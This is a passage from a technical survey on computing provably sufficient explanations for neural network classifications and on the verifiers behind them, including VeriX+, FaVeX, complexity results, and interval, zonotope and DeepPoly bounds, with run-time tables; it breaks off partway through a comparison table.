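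In Boumazouza and colleagues' three-feature example, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both minimal explanations. The deletion algorithm, taking the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, frees x₁ and then has to keep x₂ and x₃. QuickXplain starts with the halves {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}. It cannot free x₁ and x₂ together, because x₃ alone is not sufficient, so it frees x₃ instead. It then fails to free x₁, frees x₂, and confirms that x₁ has to stay. QuickXplain uses five queries where the deletion algorithm uses three, but its explanation has one feature instead of two.

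QuickXplain helps little when the pixel order is already good. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it shortened the average explanation by half a pixel but took 31% longer than binary search. With VeriX's older order, it shortened the explanation by 63 pixels.

The number of queries depends strongly on the size of the explanation. In one comparison, VeriX+ with QuickXplain used 211 queries for explanations of 82 pixels on a convolutional MNIST network, and 985 queries for explanations of 489 pixels on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The deletion algorithm would have needed 1,024 queries on the CIFAR-10 network, one for each pixel, so QuickXplain saved only 39.

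### Run times from 2019 to 2026

In early work on this method, now mainly of historical interest, Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on datasets with 9 to 32 features. A mixed-integer solver found a minimal explanation in less than a second on average. For MNIST, they trained similar networks to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. An explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained 64% of the pixels, with free pixels allowed to take any value. None of the general SMT solvers they tried completed an MNIST explanation within an hour.

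Bassan and Katz then tested their method on networks that recognise all ten digits, with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. They chose the 100 images on which the network was least confident and set a limit of one hour per image. They also reimplemented the 2019 method with the same solver, Marabou. At the time limit, their method had settled 40% more pixels than the 2019 method, and its explanations were 10% smaller. When they grouped neighbouring pixels into patches and freed whole patches, every run finished in time, but the explanations were coarser and contained more pixels.

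VeriX restricted each free pixel to a small range around its original value. It took 175 seconds per image with a range of 5% on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and 854 seconds with a range of 0.5% on a small convolutional traffic-sign network.

VeriX+ is the most recent system in this line. Wu and colleagues compared it with VeriX on the same computer, using Marabou for both. The table gives averages per input, with VeriX+ using binary search.

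| Network | VeriX: size | VeriX: time | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 pixels | 92 s | 180 pixels | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 pixels | 439 s | 101 pixels | 42 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 pixels | 1,898 s | 356 pixels | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 pixels | 1,617 s | 554 pixels | 371 s |
| Aircraft taxiing, transformer | 150 pixels | 749 s | 91 pixels | 378 s |
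| Film reviews, transformer | 20 words or word parts | 161 s | 15 words or word parts | 37 s |

The taxiing network uses a camera image of 27 × 54 pixels to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line. The last network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its averages leave out reviews whose explanations had 50 or more words or word parts, so the averages understate the typical explanation size.

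These improvements cut running time by up to a factor of ten by using fewer and better-chosen queries, but the networks are still small. Wu and colleagues state that VeriX+ does not scale to today's large models, including language models, and attribute this to the inherent complexity of the problem.

### How explanations inherit the difficulty of verification

The argument behind this view has four premises:

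1. Unless P = NP, no complete verifier answers every query in polynomial time.
2. Checking whether a set is a sufficient reason is a verification query.
3. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes many such checks.
4. Finding a minimum sufficient reason also requires a search among sets of features.

The translation from 3-SAT establishes the limit on verifiers. This limit also applies to explanations, because checking whether the empty set is a sufficient explanation is the same as verifying the property for the whole region.

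Barceló and colleagues use this idea to prove that checking a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. They consider networks whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. These networks can compute logical formulas because "not a" equals ReLU(1 − a) and "a and b" equals ReLU(a + b − 1). "Or" can be built from these two, since "a or b" means that a and b are not both false.

The formula "not A or B" outputs 1 when A and B are both 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this output only if the formula is true for every input. A = 1 and B = 0 makes it false, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason. Deciding whether a formula is always true is co-NP-complete, so checking whether a set is a sufficient reason is at least as hard.

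Finding a minimal explanation takes many solver queries, but the deletion algorithm needs at most one per feature, so a fast verifier would make minimal explanations fast too. VeriX's run times show how closely explanation time depends on verification time. Wu and colleagues measured the average time per solver check and per explanation on three networks of increasing complexity, letting free pixels vary by 3%.

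| Network | MNIST: check | MNIST: explanation | Traffic signs: check | Traffic signs: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 0.013 s | 161 s | 0.091 s | 675 s |
| Two hidden layers of 30 neurons | 0.055 s | 616 s | 0.257 s | 1,830 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.484 s | 4,957 s | 1.574 s | 12,935 s |

From the first network to the last, MNIST checks became 37 times slower and explanations 31 times slower. For traffic signs, checks became 17 times slower and explanations 19 times slower. Checks that averaged only a second and a half led to explanations that took more than three and a half hours.

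Minimum explanations are harder in a different way. Finding one requires deciding whether some set of at most k features exists such that every input that agrees with the original on those features has the property. An MNIST image has about 10^39 sets of 20 pixels, and even if someone guesses a correct set, confirming it is co-NP-complete.

Questions of the form "is there a choice such that all cases work?" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ (sigma-two-p), provided that checking a single case is easy. The class contains the problems that would be in NP if NP questions could be answered instantly. Computer scientists generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a minimum sufficient reason for ReLU networks is one of these hardest problems, which are called Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

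Some of this difficulty comes from the search among sets, which could remain hard even with an instant verifier. In a decision tree, checking a sufficient reason takes linear time, yet Barceló and colleagues show that finding a minimum one is NP-complete.

Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm uses counterexamples to find minimum explanations. Each counterexample changes some features, and any sufficient reason must include at least one of them, since otherwise it would allow the counterexample. The algorithm collects these sets of changed features, finds the smallest set that contains at least one feature from each, and uses the verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier returns a new counterexample and the process repeats.

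In the three-feature example, the algorithm starts with the empty set. If the verifier returns a counterexample that changes x₁ and x₂, the algorithm may next try {x₂}, for which the only possible counterexamples change x₁ and x₃. The smallest set that includes a feature from both {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} is {x₁}, which is sufficient and therefore minimum. This example takes three queries, but in general the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

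On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the minimum explanations had 9.4 features on average and took 2.9 seconds, while minimal ones had 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds. On MNIST, the algorithm found no minimum explanation within an hour.

Bassan and Katz instead estimated how much larger a minimal explanation is than a minimum one. If changing one pixel alone can alter the label, every explanation has to contain that pixel. If changing two pixels together can alter it, every explanation has to contain at least one of them. Counting such cases gives a lower bound on the size of a minimum explanation. After an hour, their explanations were on average at most 1.61 times as large as this bound for MNIST and 1.19 times for images of clothing. For users who can accept a slightly larger explanation, the Σ₂ᵖ result may matter less than the time each query takes.

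### Where the argument has less force

All these complexity results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues point out. They suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice. For several reasons, explanations are sometimes easier to produce than the argument implies.

Many of the queries are easy because the deletion algorithm starts with one free feature and adds others gradually. Bassan and Katz found that verifiers are fast when only one pixel varies and slow down as more pixels are freed. They also found that explanations for their clothing network were larger than those for their digit network but took less time to compute. A large explanation leaves few features free, which keeps the queries simple. The hardest queries therefore come late, and these are also the ones that make an explanation small.

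Bassan and Katz avoid some of these late queries. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they set the free pixels to the values in that counterexample and then run queries that vary only one of the remaining pixels at a time. If varying a pixel changes the label, that pixel has to stay in the explanation. Of their three techniques for speeding up the search, this one contributed most to the number of pixels settled within the hour. However, it can only show that a pixel is needed, so the verifier still has to prove the property for the full region to show that a pixel is unnecessary.

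Successive queries may differ in only one feature, so a solver that can add and remove constraints does not have to solve each one from scratch. Ignatiev and colleagues chose their solvers for this reason, although faster specialised verifiers already existed.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) makes the solver queries simpler by dividing the range of an input feature into two or three parts and simplifying the network separately for each part. This cut explanation times by up to about 40% for deeper networks on some datasets. For small networks, handling several parts often took more time than the simpler queries saved.

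Users can also choose a smaller region. This usually makes the queries faster and the explanation shorter, but the explanation guarantees less. For one MNIST image of a 0, VeriX found some pixels that could take any value without changing the label, and others that could vary only by 10% or 5%. When Wu and colleagues reduced the range to 1%, every pixel could vary within it without changing the label, so the explanation was empty. That result is correct, but it doesn't show which parts of the image matter.

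Adversarial training can also shorten explanations. Wu and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples, images altered to mislead it. At a range of 5%, the share of correctly classified images with empty explanations rose from 4% to 52%, and the average size of the non-empty explanations fell from 177 to 128 pixels. Shorter explanations can therefore reflect a more robust network as well as a weaker question.

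Users can avoid verification entirely if they give up guarantees about infinitely many inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz explain a network's overall behaviour on a fixed dataset by finding features that preserve its outputs with at least a given probability, averaged over the data. For any model that computes its outputs in polynomial time, finding a minimal explanation of this kind also takes polynomial time, because running the model on the data replaces verification. But the explanation describes average behaviour on known data, so a new input can violate it.

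### Why a proof of a property is not yet an explanation

A proof that a network is safe usually does not explain the network's decisions. A proof by branch and bound is a list of cases, each with a bound that rules out a violation. In the two-neuron example, the proof that g is at most 2 consists of four triangles and the largest value of g on each. It does not identify x or y as the reason for the output at a particular point.

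Reluplex proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below its limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs do not show whether distance alone is enough. To find out, the solver has to search again with the speeds varying over a wider range, because the old proofs don't cover the new inputs. Within the original region, the property holds for every input, so the only minimal sufficient reason is the empty set.

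VeriX also makes the general point that verifying a fixed property does not show why a network makes a specific prediction. Asking a new "why" question changes the property, the region or the features that stay fixed, and each change creates a new query. The deletion algorithm makes many such changes and builds an explanation by comparing the queries that succeed with those that fail.

A proof can contain more information than the answer to its query. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues extract some of it with Craig interpolation. Given a proof that two formulas contradict each other, this technique from logic produces a third formula that follows from the first and still contradicts the second. Here the first formula describes the original input, and the second describes the network giving a different class. The third formula describes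 a set of inputs, including the original, that are all guaranteed to get the same class.

Their example has three features, each between 0 and 4, and the input is (1, 1, 3). One minimal sufficient reason fixes x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. A more general explanation is the rule x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, which guarantees the same class for infinitely many combinations of x₁ and x₃. Unlike a list of fixed features, such a rule can show how features work together.

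Interpolation makes better use of a proof, but the solver has to find the proof first. The form of the resulting rule depends on the interpolation method, and Kolárik and colleagues note that standard methods give users little control over it. A rule with hundreds of pixels and many inequalities may be correct but unreadable.

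## What happens to an explanation when the solver runs out of time

When a query about a feature runs out of time, the deletion algorithm and VeriX+ keep that feature in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain features that a faster verifier would have freed.

To measure how much larger explanations can become, Wu and colleagues replaced VeriX's exact solver with DeepPoly, a fast method that computes bounds without splitting into cases and returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. The average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. The network and images were the same, so the 150 extra pixels come from the weaker verifier. For traffic signs, explanations grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, because each pixel could vary by only 0.5% and bounds alone were often enough.

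In VeriX+, the check on a set of free pixels returns "false" both when the solver finds a counterexample and when it stops without an answer, as Wu and colleagues describe. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also treats a timeout as a counterexample. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation then includes both pixels that can change the label and pixels whose effect the solver could not determine, and users cannot tell them apart.

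### Separating counterexamples from timeouts

De Palma and colleagues propose a definition that keeps the two kinds of features apart. It divides the features into three sets:

- **Invariants** are features that the verifier has proved may vary.
- **Counterfactuals** are features for which the verifier found a counterexample.
- **Unknowns** are features for which the verifier reached no answer.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. Because these sets depend on what a particular verifier can settle, De Palma and colleagues call it a verifier-optimal robust explanation.

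The new definition also lets a feature that causes a timeout keep varying in all later queries, together with the invariants and the feature under test. The standard procedure returns such a feature to its original value and keeps it fixed.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small classifier trained on breast cancer data. It has four ReLUs and nine inputs, each of which may vary by up to 0.6. A solver could quickly check all 16 on/off patterns of the ReLUs, so the timeouts in the example stand in for those of larger networks.

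| Feature tested | Standard: features already varying | Standard: answer | New: features already varying | New: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, in turn | the ones before it | proved | the ones before it | proved |
| 6 | 1–5 | counterexample | 1–5 | counterexample |
| 7 | 1–5 | timeout | 1–5 | timeout |
| 8 | 1–5 | proved | 1–5 and 7 | counterexample |
| 9 | 1–5 and 8 | timeout | 1–5 and 7 | counterexample |

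The standard explanation is {6, 7, 9}, and it doesn't show that two of its three features are included because of timeouts. The new explanation, {6, 7, 8, 9}, adds feature 8 and marks 6, 8 and 9 as counterfactuals and 7 as unknown. The counterexample for feature 8 must also change feature 7, since the standard run proved that features 1–5 and 8 cannot change the prediction unless feature 7 changes too.

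The explanation would be smaller if the unsettled feature, 7, turned out to be harmless. If features 1–5 and 7 can all vary together without changing the prediction, {6, 8, 9} is a sufficient reason, and it is minimal because there is a counterexample for each of its features. Otherwise, {6, 8, 9} is not sufficient. Only {6, 7, 8, 9} has been proven sufficient.

### Results on larger networks

De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions on two convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs. The larger one has 17 million parameters and comes from research on training networks to be easier to verify. Both comparisons used the OVAL verifier with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

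| Network and data | Definition | Pixels in explanation | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs, MNIST | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 2,690 s |
| | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 613 s |
| 25,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 8,984 s |
| | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 14,318 s |
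| | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 25,487 s |
| | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

On the larger network, a standard explanation took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image. In that time, the verifier found no counterexample for any pixel in the explanation, so none of these pixels is known to be necessary.

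The standard procedure fails here because it adds only one unproved pixel at a time. A single extra pixel can rarely change the label, so usually no counterexample exists, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Under the new definition, the unsettled pixels accumulate until together they can change the label. Counterexamples are then easy to find, and finding one ends the query early. The time per pixel in the MNIST explanations fell from about 32 seconds to 10.

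The explanations grew by less than 3%. Some growth is likely, because the algorithm can rarely free more features after the verifier first returns "unknown". Every later region contains the region that the verifier failed to settle, so a proof for the later region would settle the earlier one too. But with a good feature order, few features that could be freed remain at that point.

The explanations are still large. On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, they cover 58% of the pixels of an MNIST image and 72% of those of a CIFAR-10 image. Trying the pixels in other orders gave MNIST explanations of 429 to 552 pixels. De Palma and colleagues therefore focus on the counterfactuals, which contain about a quarter of the pixels of an MNIST image. In one of their example images, the counterfactual pixels show how the digit could become another, while the standard explanation covers too much of the image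 to show anything. A few such images make it plausible that the counterfactuals are useful, but they do not show that users generally find a set of 200 pixels informative.

The size of the region also matters. The larger network was trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but the explanations in the table allow changes of up to 0.25 and 16/255. For CIFAR-10, that is eight times the limit used in training.

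### How FaVeX shortens the search

De Palma and colleagues computed all of these explanations with their algorithm FaVeX, which can produce both kinds. It starts with the same binary search as VeriX+ but gives each batch query only a tenth of the normal time limit, because a failed batch can still be split.

Once FaVeX reaches a single feature that it cannot free, it stops using batches and tests the remaining features one by one. It tests the features most likely to be free first, so after this failure most batches would also fail, and each failed batch wastes a query.

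FaVeX orders pixels slightly differently from VeriX+. It ranks them by a lower bound on the predicted class's margin over its closest rival, which the verifier has to prove is positive, while VeriX+ uses a lower bound on the predicted class's score alone. The difference in results is small. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, the FaVeX order reduced the average explanation from 357 pixels to 352, and on MNIST the VeriX+ order often did better.

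FaVeX also narrows the search for counterexamples. Suppose features 1 to 5 are free and the last search ended at a point z, where the network still predicts the original class but by a small margin. When feature 6 is added, FaVeX first keeps features 1 to 5 at their values in z and varies only feature 6. It searches from 128 starting points in parallel, following the gradient towards a smaller margin. If this finds a counterexample, the verifier doesn't need to search for a proof. Otherwise, it runs the full query, so the shortcut cannot lead to a false proof.

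Bassan and Katz's one-pixel queries, described above, use a similar idea, but they start from a confirmed counterexample and call a verifier. FaVeX can start from an input that is almost a counterexample, and its search takes much less computation.

The next table shows how the average time changed as De Palma and colleagues added these techniques one after another. The third column gives times for a reimplementation of VeriX+'s binary search that uses the same verifier as the other columns. The rows for small networks are for standard explanations, and the remaining rows are for verifier-optimal ones.

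| Network and data | One by one | Binary search | + reused case splits | + narrowed counterexample search | + switch to single features (FaVeX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs, traffic signs | 518 s | 345 s | not used | 56 s | 26 s |
| 100 ReLUs, traffic signs | 688 s | 477 s | 275 s | 55 s | 30 s |
| 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 468 s | 198 s | 111 s | 25 s | 14 s |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 9,116 s | 5,407 s | 4,447 s |
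| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 6,869 s | 8,284 s | 8,231 s | 8,305 s | 6,533 s |

On the small networks, FaVeX was 13 to 16 times as fast as binary search, mostly because of the narrowed counterexample search. On the largest MNIST network, it was about twice as fast. The narrowed search also raised the average number of counterfactuals on that network from 151 to 196 by finding counterexamples that the ordinary search had missed.

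In the last row, for CIFAR-10 images on the largest network, FaVeX was only 5% faster than testing every pixel in turn. Binary search alone was slower than testing in turn, because most of the image belongs to the explanation, so most batches fail. The large savings on this network come much more from the new definition, which lets the verifier stop at a counterexample, than from the better algorithm.

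### Reusing earlier case splits

Neural network verifiers normally start each query from scratch, however similar it is to the last one. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, showed how to reuse earlier work in a related case, when the network changes slightly and the query stays the same. In their example, the verifier computes bounds for nine nodes of a search tree, four intermediate and five final. For the updated network, it can start from the five final nodes. By also removing splits that had helped little, their tool IVAN needed only three bound computations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, IVAN made verification 2.4 times as fast on average.

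FaVeX applies a simpler version of this to a fixed network with a changing region. In the breast cancer example, the query that lets features 1–5 and 8 vary needs two splits. The verifier splits on one ReLU, then splits the inactive case on another, which leaves three cases. When feature 9 can also vary, FaVeX starts with these three cases.

Reusing the division into cases is sound even though the region has grown, because the three cases cover every possible input and FaVeX computes new bounds for each. An unhelpful division therefore cannot produce a false proof. To limit unhelpful splits, FaVeX starts afresh if the list of cases becomes too long. Once it is testing features one by one, it also starts afresh after a timeout, because the inherited cases would probably cause another.

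Reuse cut the time by more than 40% on the networks with 100 ReLUs but made almost no difference on the convolutional networks. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional networks' much larger number of ReLUs, which makes a split that helped with one query unlikely to help with the next.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conclusions as well as splits. They extend the clause learning of solvers such as NeuralSAT from one query to a series, so that the solver can skip combinations of ReLU states that it ruled out in an earlier query. A conclusion carries over only if the new query's input region lies inside the earlier one, because a combination that contains no violation when five features vary may contain one when a sixth varies too.

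Explanation algorithms offer few opportunities for this kind of reuse, because freeing features makes the region larger. The region shrinks only when a batch fails and the algorithm tries part of that batch. In an experiment with 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced reusable conflicts. For those 70, reuse reduced the average explanation from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels within the same time limit. An average of 92 recorded conflicts per image led to only about two useful deductions.

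The same technique worked better where regions shrink more regularly. When Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest safe radius around MNIST images, each query could reuse the conflicts from all larger radii, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds for queries about a spacecraft docking controller, in which the verifier repeatedly halves a difficult input region. How much reuse helps therefore depends on how the queries relate to each other, and explanation queries are an unfavourable case.

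### How the time grows with the network

De Palma and colleagues report FaVeX's average time per MNIST image for four networks.

| ReLUs | Time | Pixels in explanation | Radius | Images | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 s | 71 | 0.1 | 100 | standard |
| 100 | 48 s | 83 | 0.2 | 100 | standard |
| about 25,000 | 613 s | 255 | 0.25 | 10 | verifier-optimal |
| about 230,000 | 4,447 s | 457 | 0.25 | 3 | verifier-optimal |

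The networks differ in architecture and training method as well as size, so the rows do not give a growth rate. The last two rows are the most comparable, because they use the same radius, type of explanation and time limit. Between them, the number of ReLUs grows about ninefold and the time about sevenfold.

This is consistent with the exponential worst case, because the time limit caps how long each query can run. With 784 pixels and at most a minute for each single-pixel query, an explanation takes at most about 13 hours, plus the time for the short batch queries, however hard the network is to verify. A query that is too hard to finish within the limit is recorded as unknown instead of running longer. From the third network to the fourth, the average number of unknowns rose from 94 to 249. Run times for large networks are therefore meaningful only together with the number of features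 left unsettled.

Explanation time also grows with network size when the verifier, like DeepPoly, never splits into cases. Using DeepPoly, VeriX took 2.3 seconds per check and half an hour per image on an MNIST network with about 51,000 ReLUs. On a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 ReLUs, it took 8.5 seconds per check and almost two and a half hours per image. Computing bounds takes longer for a larger network, and VeriX repeated this for every pixel.

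De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that taking an hour or more per image is still a severe limitation, since their largest network is small compared with many used in practice and was trained to be verifiable.

### Whether the explanation still describes the network

A verifier-optimal explanation is defined by what a particular program can prove, which seems odd because an explanation is supposed to describe the network's decision. Two verifiers can give different verifier-optimal explanations of the same decision, even if they test the features in the same order.

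De Palma and colleagues reply that verifiers can rarely achieve the ideal in the standard definition for large networks. Whenever they can, the two definitions agree. For example, a complete verifier with no deadline never returns "unknown", so the verifier-optimal explanation is an ordinary minimal one. They also argue that their explanations are more informative, because the counterfactuals are clearly decisive for the prediction.

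The reply is convincing on the first point, because an explanation computed with a deadline under the standard definition depends on the verifier just as much but doesn't show where. Parts of the new explanation are also true of the network regardless of the verifier. The proof shows that the counterfactuals and unknowns together are sufficient, and anyone can run the network on a counterexample to confirm that the label changes.

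The division between counterfactuals and unknowns is less informative about the network. For the same three MNIST images, testing pixels one by one gave 142 counterfactuals on average and FaVeX gave 207, although the explanations had almost the same total size. Changing only the number of stored cases could lower FaVeX's average to 186. A faster computer could also move pixels from one set to the other, because the time limit is set in seconds. Limiting the number of case splits instead, which some verifiers already do, would remove much of the dependence on hardware.

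"Decisive" is also too strong for the counterfactuals. In the breast cancer example, feature 8 is a counterfactual, and the counterexample shows that it can help change the prediction when feature 7 also varies. But not every explanation needs feature 8, because {6, 7, 9} is a sufficient reason without it.

The example also conflicts with one condition of the formal definition, which is that the verifier must be unable to free any feature of the explanation when only that feature and the invariants vary. The standard run proved that feature 8 can be freed this way, with features 1–5 as the invariants. FaVeX doesn't find this proof because it lets feature 7 vary at the same time. It could retest each remaining feature with the unknowns fixed, but queries of this kind took the standard method four hours per MNIST image.

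## Replacing exact solving with bounds

A verifier can prove that an output stays below 20 by finding any upper bound below 20, even if it is not the exact maximum. Many verifiers therefore compute a simple set that contains every value the network can produce, and possibly some it can't. If every value in this set is below 20, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the values that break the limit may be ones the network never produces, so the verifier has to answer "unknown" or analyze the network more closely.

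Abstract interpretation is the general theory of computing such sets. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) describes its two ingredients, abstract domains and abstract transformers. An abstract domain is a family of sets that a computer can store in little memory, such as boxes. An abstract transformer handles one operation, taking a set that contains all possible inputs and returning a set that contains all possible results. The verifier starts with the input region and applies one transformer after another until it reaches the output. No transformer drops a reachable value, so the result is sound even if the sets are crude.

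### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new bounds are

l' = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u' = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

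The steering-angle network computes f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The first neuron lies in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11], so the interval for the output is [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]. The true range is [6, 16]. An output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. Intervals allow this because they do not record that both neurons depend on the same inputs. Interval analysts call this the dependency problem.

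The problem can also enlarge an explanation. At the input (4, 1), {y} is a sufficient reason for f being at most 9, because f stays between 6 and 8 when only x varies. Intervals give a range of 4 to 10, so a verifier that relied on them would have to keep x in the explanation.

Smaller input ranges reduce the error. When Wang and colleagues halve the range of y, the output intervals are [2, 16] for y between 1 and 3, and [6, 20] for y between 3 and 5. Together these cover [2, 20], which proves that the angle never exceeds 20. Wang and colleagues also prove that cutting every input range into N equal parts shrinks the error at least in proportion to 1/N, so enough splitting gives any desired accuracy. But the number of boxes this creates is N to the power of the number of inputs. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 boxes, and halving those of 784 pixels gives about 10^236.

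### Symbolic intervals and ReluVal

Wang and colleagues' verifier ReluVal reduces the dependency problem by storing each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear expressions in the inputs instead of as numbers. In the steering-angle network neither ReLU is unstable, so the expressions combine to x + 2y. Only then does ReluVal insert the ranges of x and y, which gives the exact range of [6, 16].

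An unstable ReLU breaks this chain, because no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0. It keeps the upper formula if that formula is never negative in the region, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value there. In the first hidden layer the lower and upper formulas are the same, so an unstable neuron always becomes an interval from 0 to u, which loses how the neuron depends on the inputs.

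For example, in the two-neuron network g(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y between −1 and 1, both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2. Each output is then bounded by [0, 2], so the upper bound on g is 4. Plain intervals also give 4, but the true maximum is 2.

When its bounds are too loose, ReluVal halves one input range and analyses both halves. To choose which range to halve, it uses bounds on the gradient to estimate how strongly each input can affect the output. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each half in case this is a counterexample. If the output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. In the steering-angle network, the output rises with both inputs, so two corners of the region would be enough.

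In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as the exact solver Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. ReluVal took about four hours to prove a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days. The speed-up varied greatly between properties. ReluVal checked one in 47 seconds that took Reluplex more than two days, but it was barely faster at checking whether "clear of conflict" is ever the worst option. Some of the advantage came from parallel computing, because ReluVal can process separate input boxes on separate processor cores.

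ReluVal also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors cannot lead to a false proof. Wang and colleagues had to leave two networks out of one comparison because rounding errors had made Reluplex report false counterexamples for them.

ReluVal splits input ranges, which suits the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. It did less well on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. When each pixel could change by one step on a scale of 0 to 255, ReluVal proved that 956 of 1,000 images keep their label. With two steps it proved this for 721, and the share fell quickly towards zero as the allowed change grew to five steps.

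### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep some information about the inputs even at an unstable ReLU. Each neuron's value is a constant plus multiples of variables called noise symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the two-neuron network, x = ε₁ and y = ε₂, so the ReLU inputs are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂. Because neurons share these symbols, parts of their values can cancel.

For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, DeepZ, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built on zonotopes, sets the output to

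h = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This describes a slanted band that contains the ReLU's graph. The new noise symbol ε_new covers the width of the band. Singh and colleagues prove that no other zonotope rule for a single ReLU gives a band with a smaller area.

With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 1/2. Adding the two outputs gives

g = x + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2.

The terms with y cancel, and g lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is better than the 4 from intervals. The lower bound of −1 is worse, since g is never negative.

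Each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, and the computation in later steps grows in proportion to the number of symbols. DeepZ therefore becomes slower as the region grows, even though it never splits into cases.

### Linear bounds in DeepPoly and CROWN

The tightest convex description of a single unstable ReLU is a triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The mixed-integer encoding gives exactly this triangle when its binary variable may take any value between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron network, the upper edges are (x + y)/2 + 1 and (x − y)/2 + 1. They add up to x + 2, so g is at most 3.

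Using the full triangle generally means solving a linear program for each bound. DeepPoly, described in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), avoids this by keeping only one of the two lower edges. It keeps the edge that leaves the smaller area, which is h ≥ 0 if u is at most −l and h ≥ z otherwise. If DeepPoly kept both edges, a neuron that adds up p unstable ReLUs would already have 2^p possible lower bounds.

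DeepPoly then works backwards from the neuron being bounded. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU output with a positive weight by its upper line and each one with a negative weight by its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, then inserts their ranges. The two-neuron network is part of the DeepPoly paper's example. Substituting back to the inputs gives the bound of 3, whereas inserting the ranges of the two ReLU outputs directly gives 4.

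The same paper shows why a verifier should bound the margin between two classes directly. A further layer computes p = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and q = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two ReLU outputs of g. The class scores are p + q + 1 and q. Their separate ranges, 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, overlap, so comparing them does not show which class wins. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels q and leaves p + 1, which is at least 1, so the network always predicts the first class.

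*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses essentially the same method. CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as tanh by enclosing them between two lines. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, as zonotopes do. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron, which let it prove safe radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, it computed a bound in about a minute on one processor core.

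The next table compares the methods on both small networks. The last column shows roughly how the work grows for L layers of n neurons each, with d inputs and p noise symbols.

| Method | Bounds on g (true range 0 to 2) | Bounds on f (true range 6 to 16) | Growth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | 0 to 22 | n²L |
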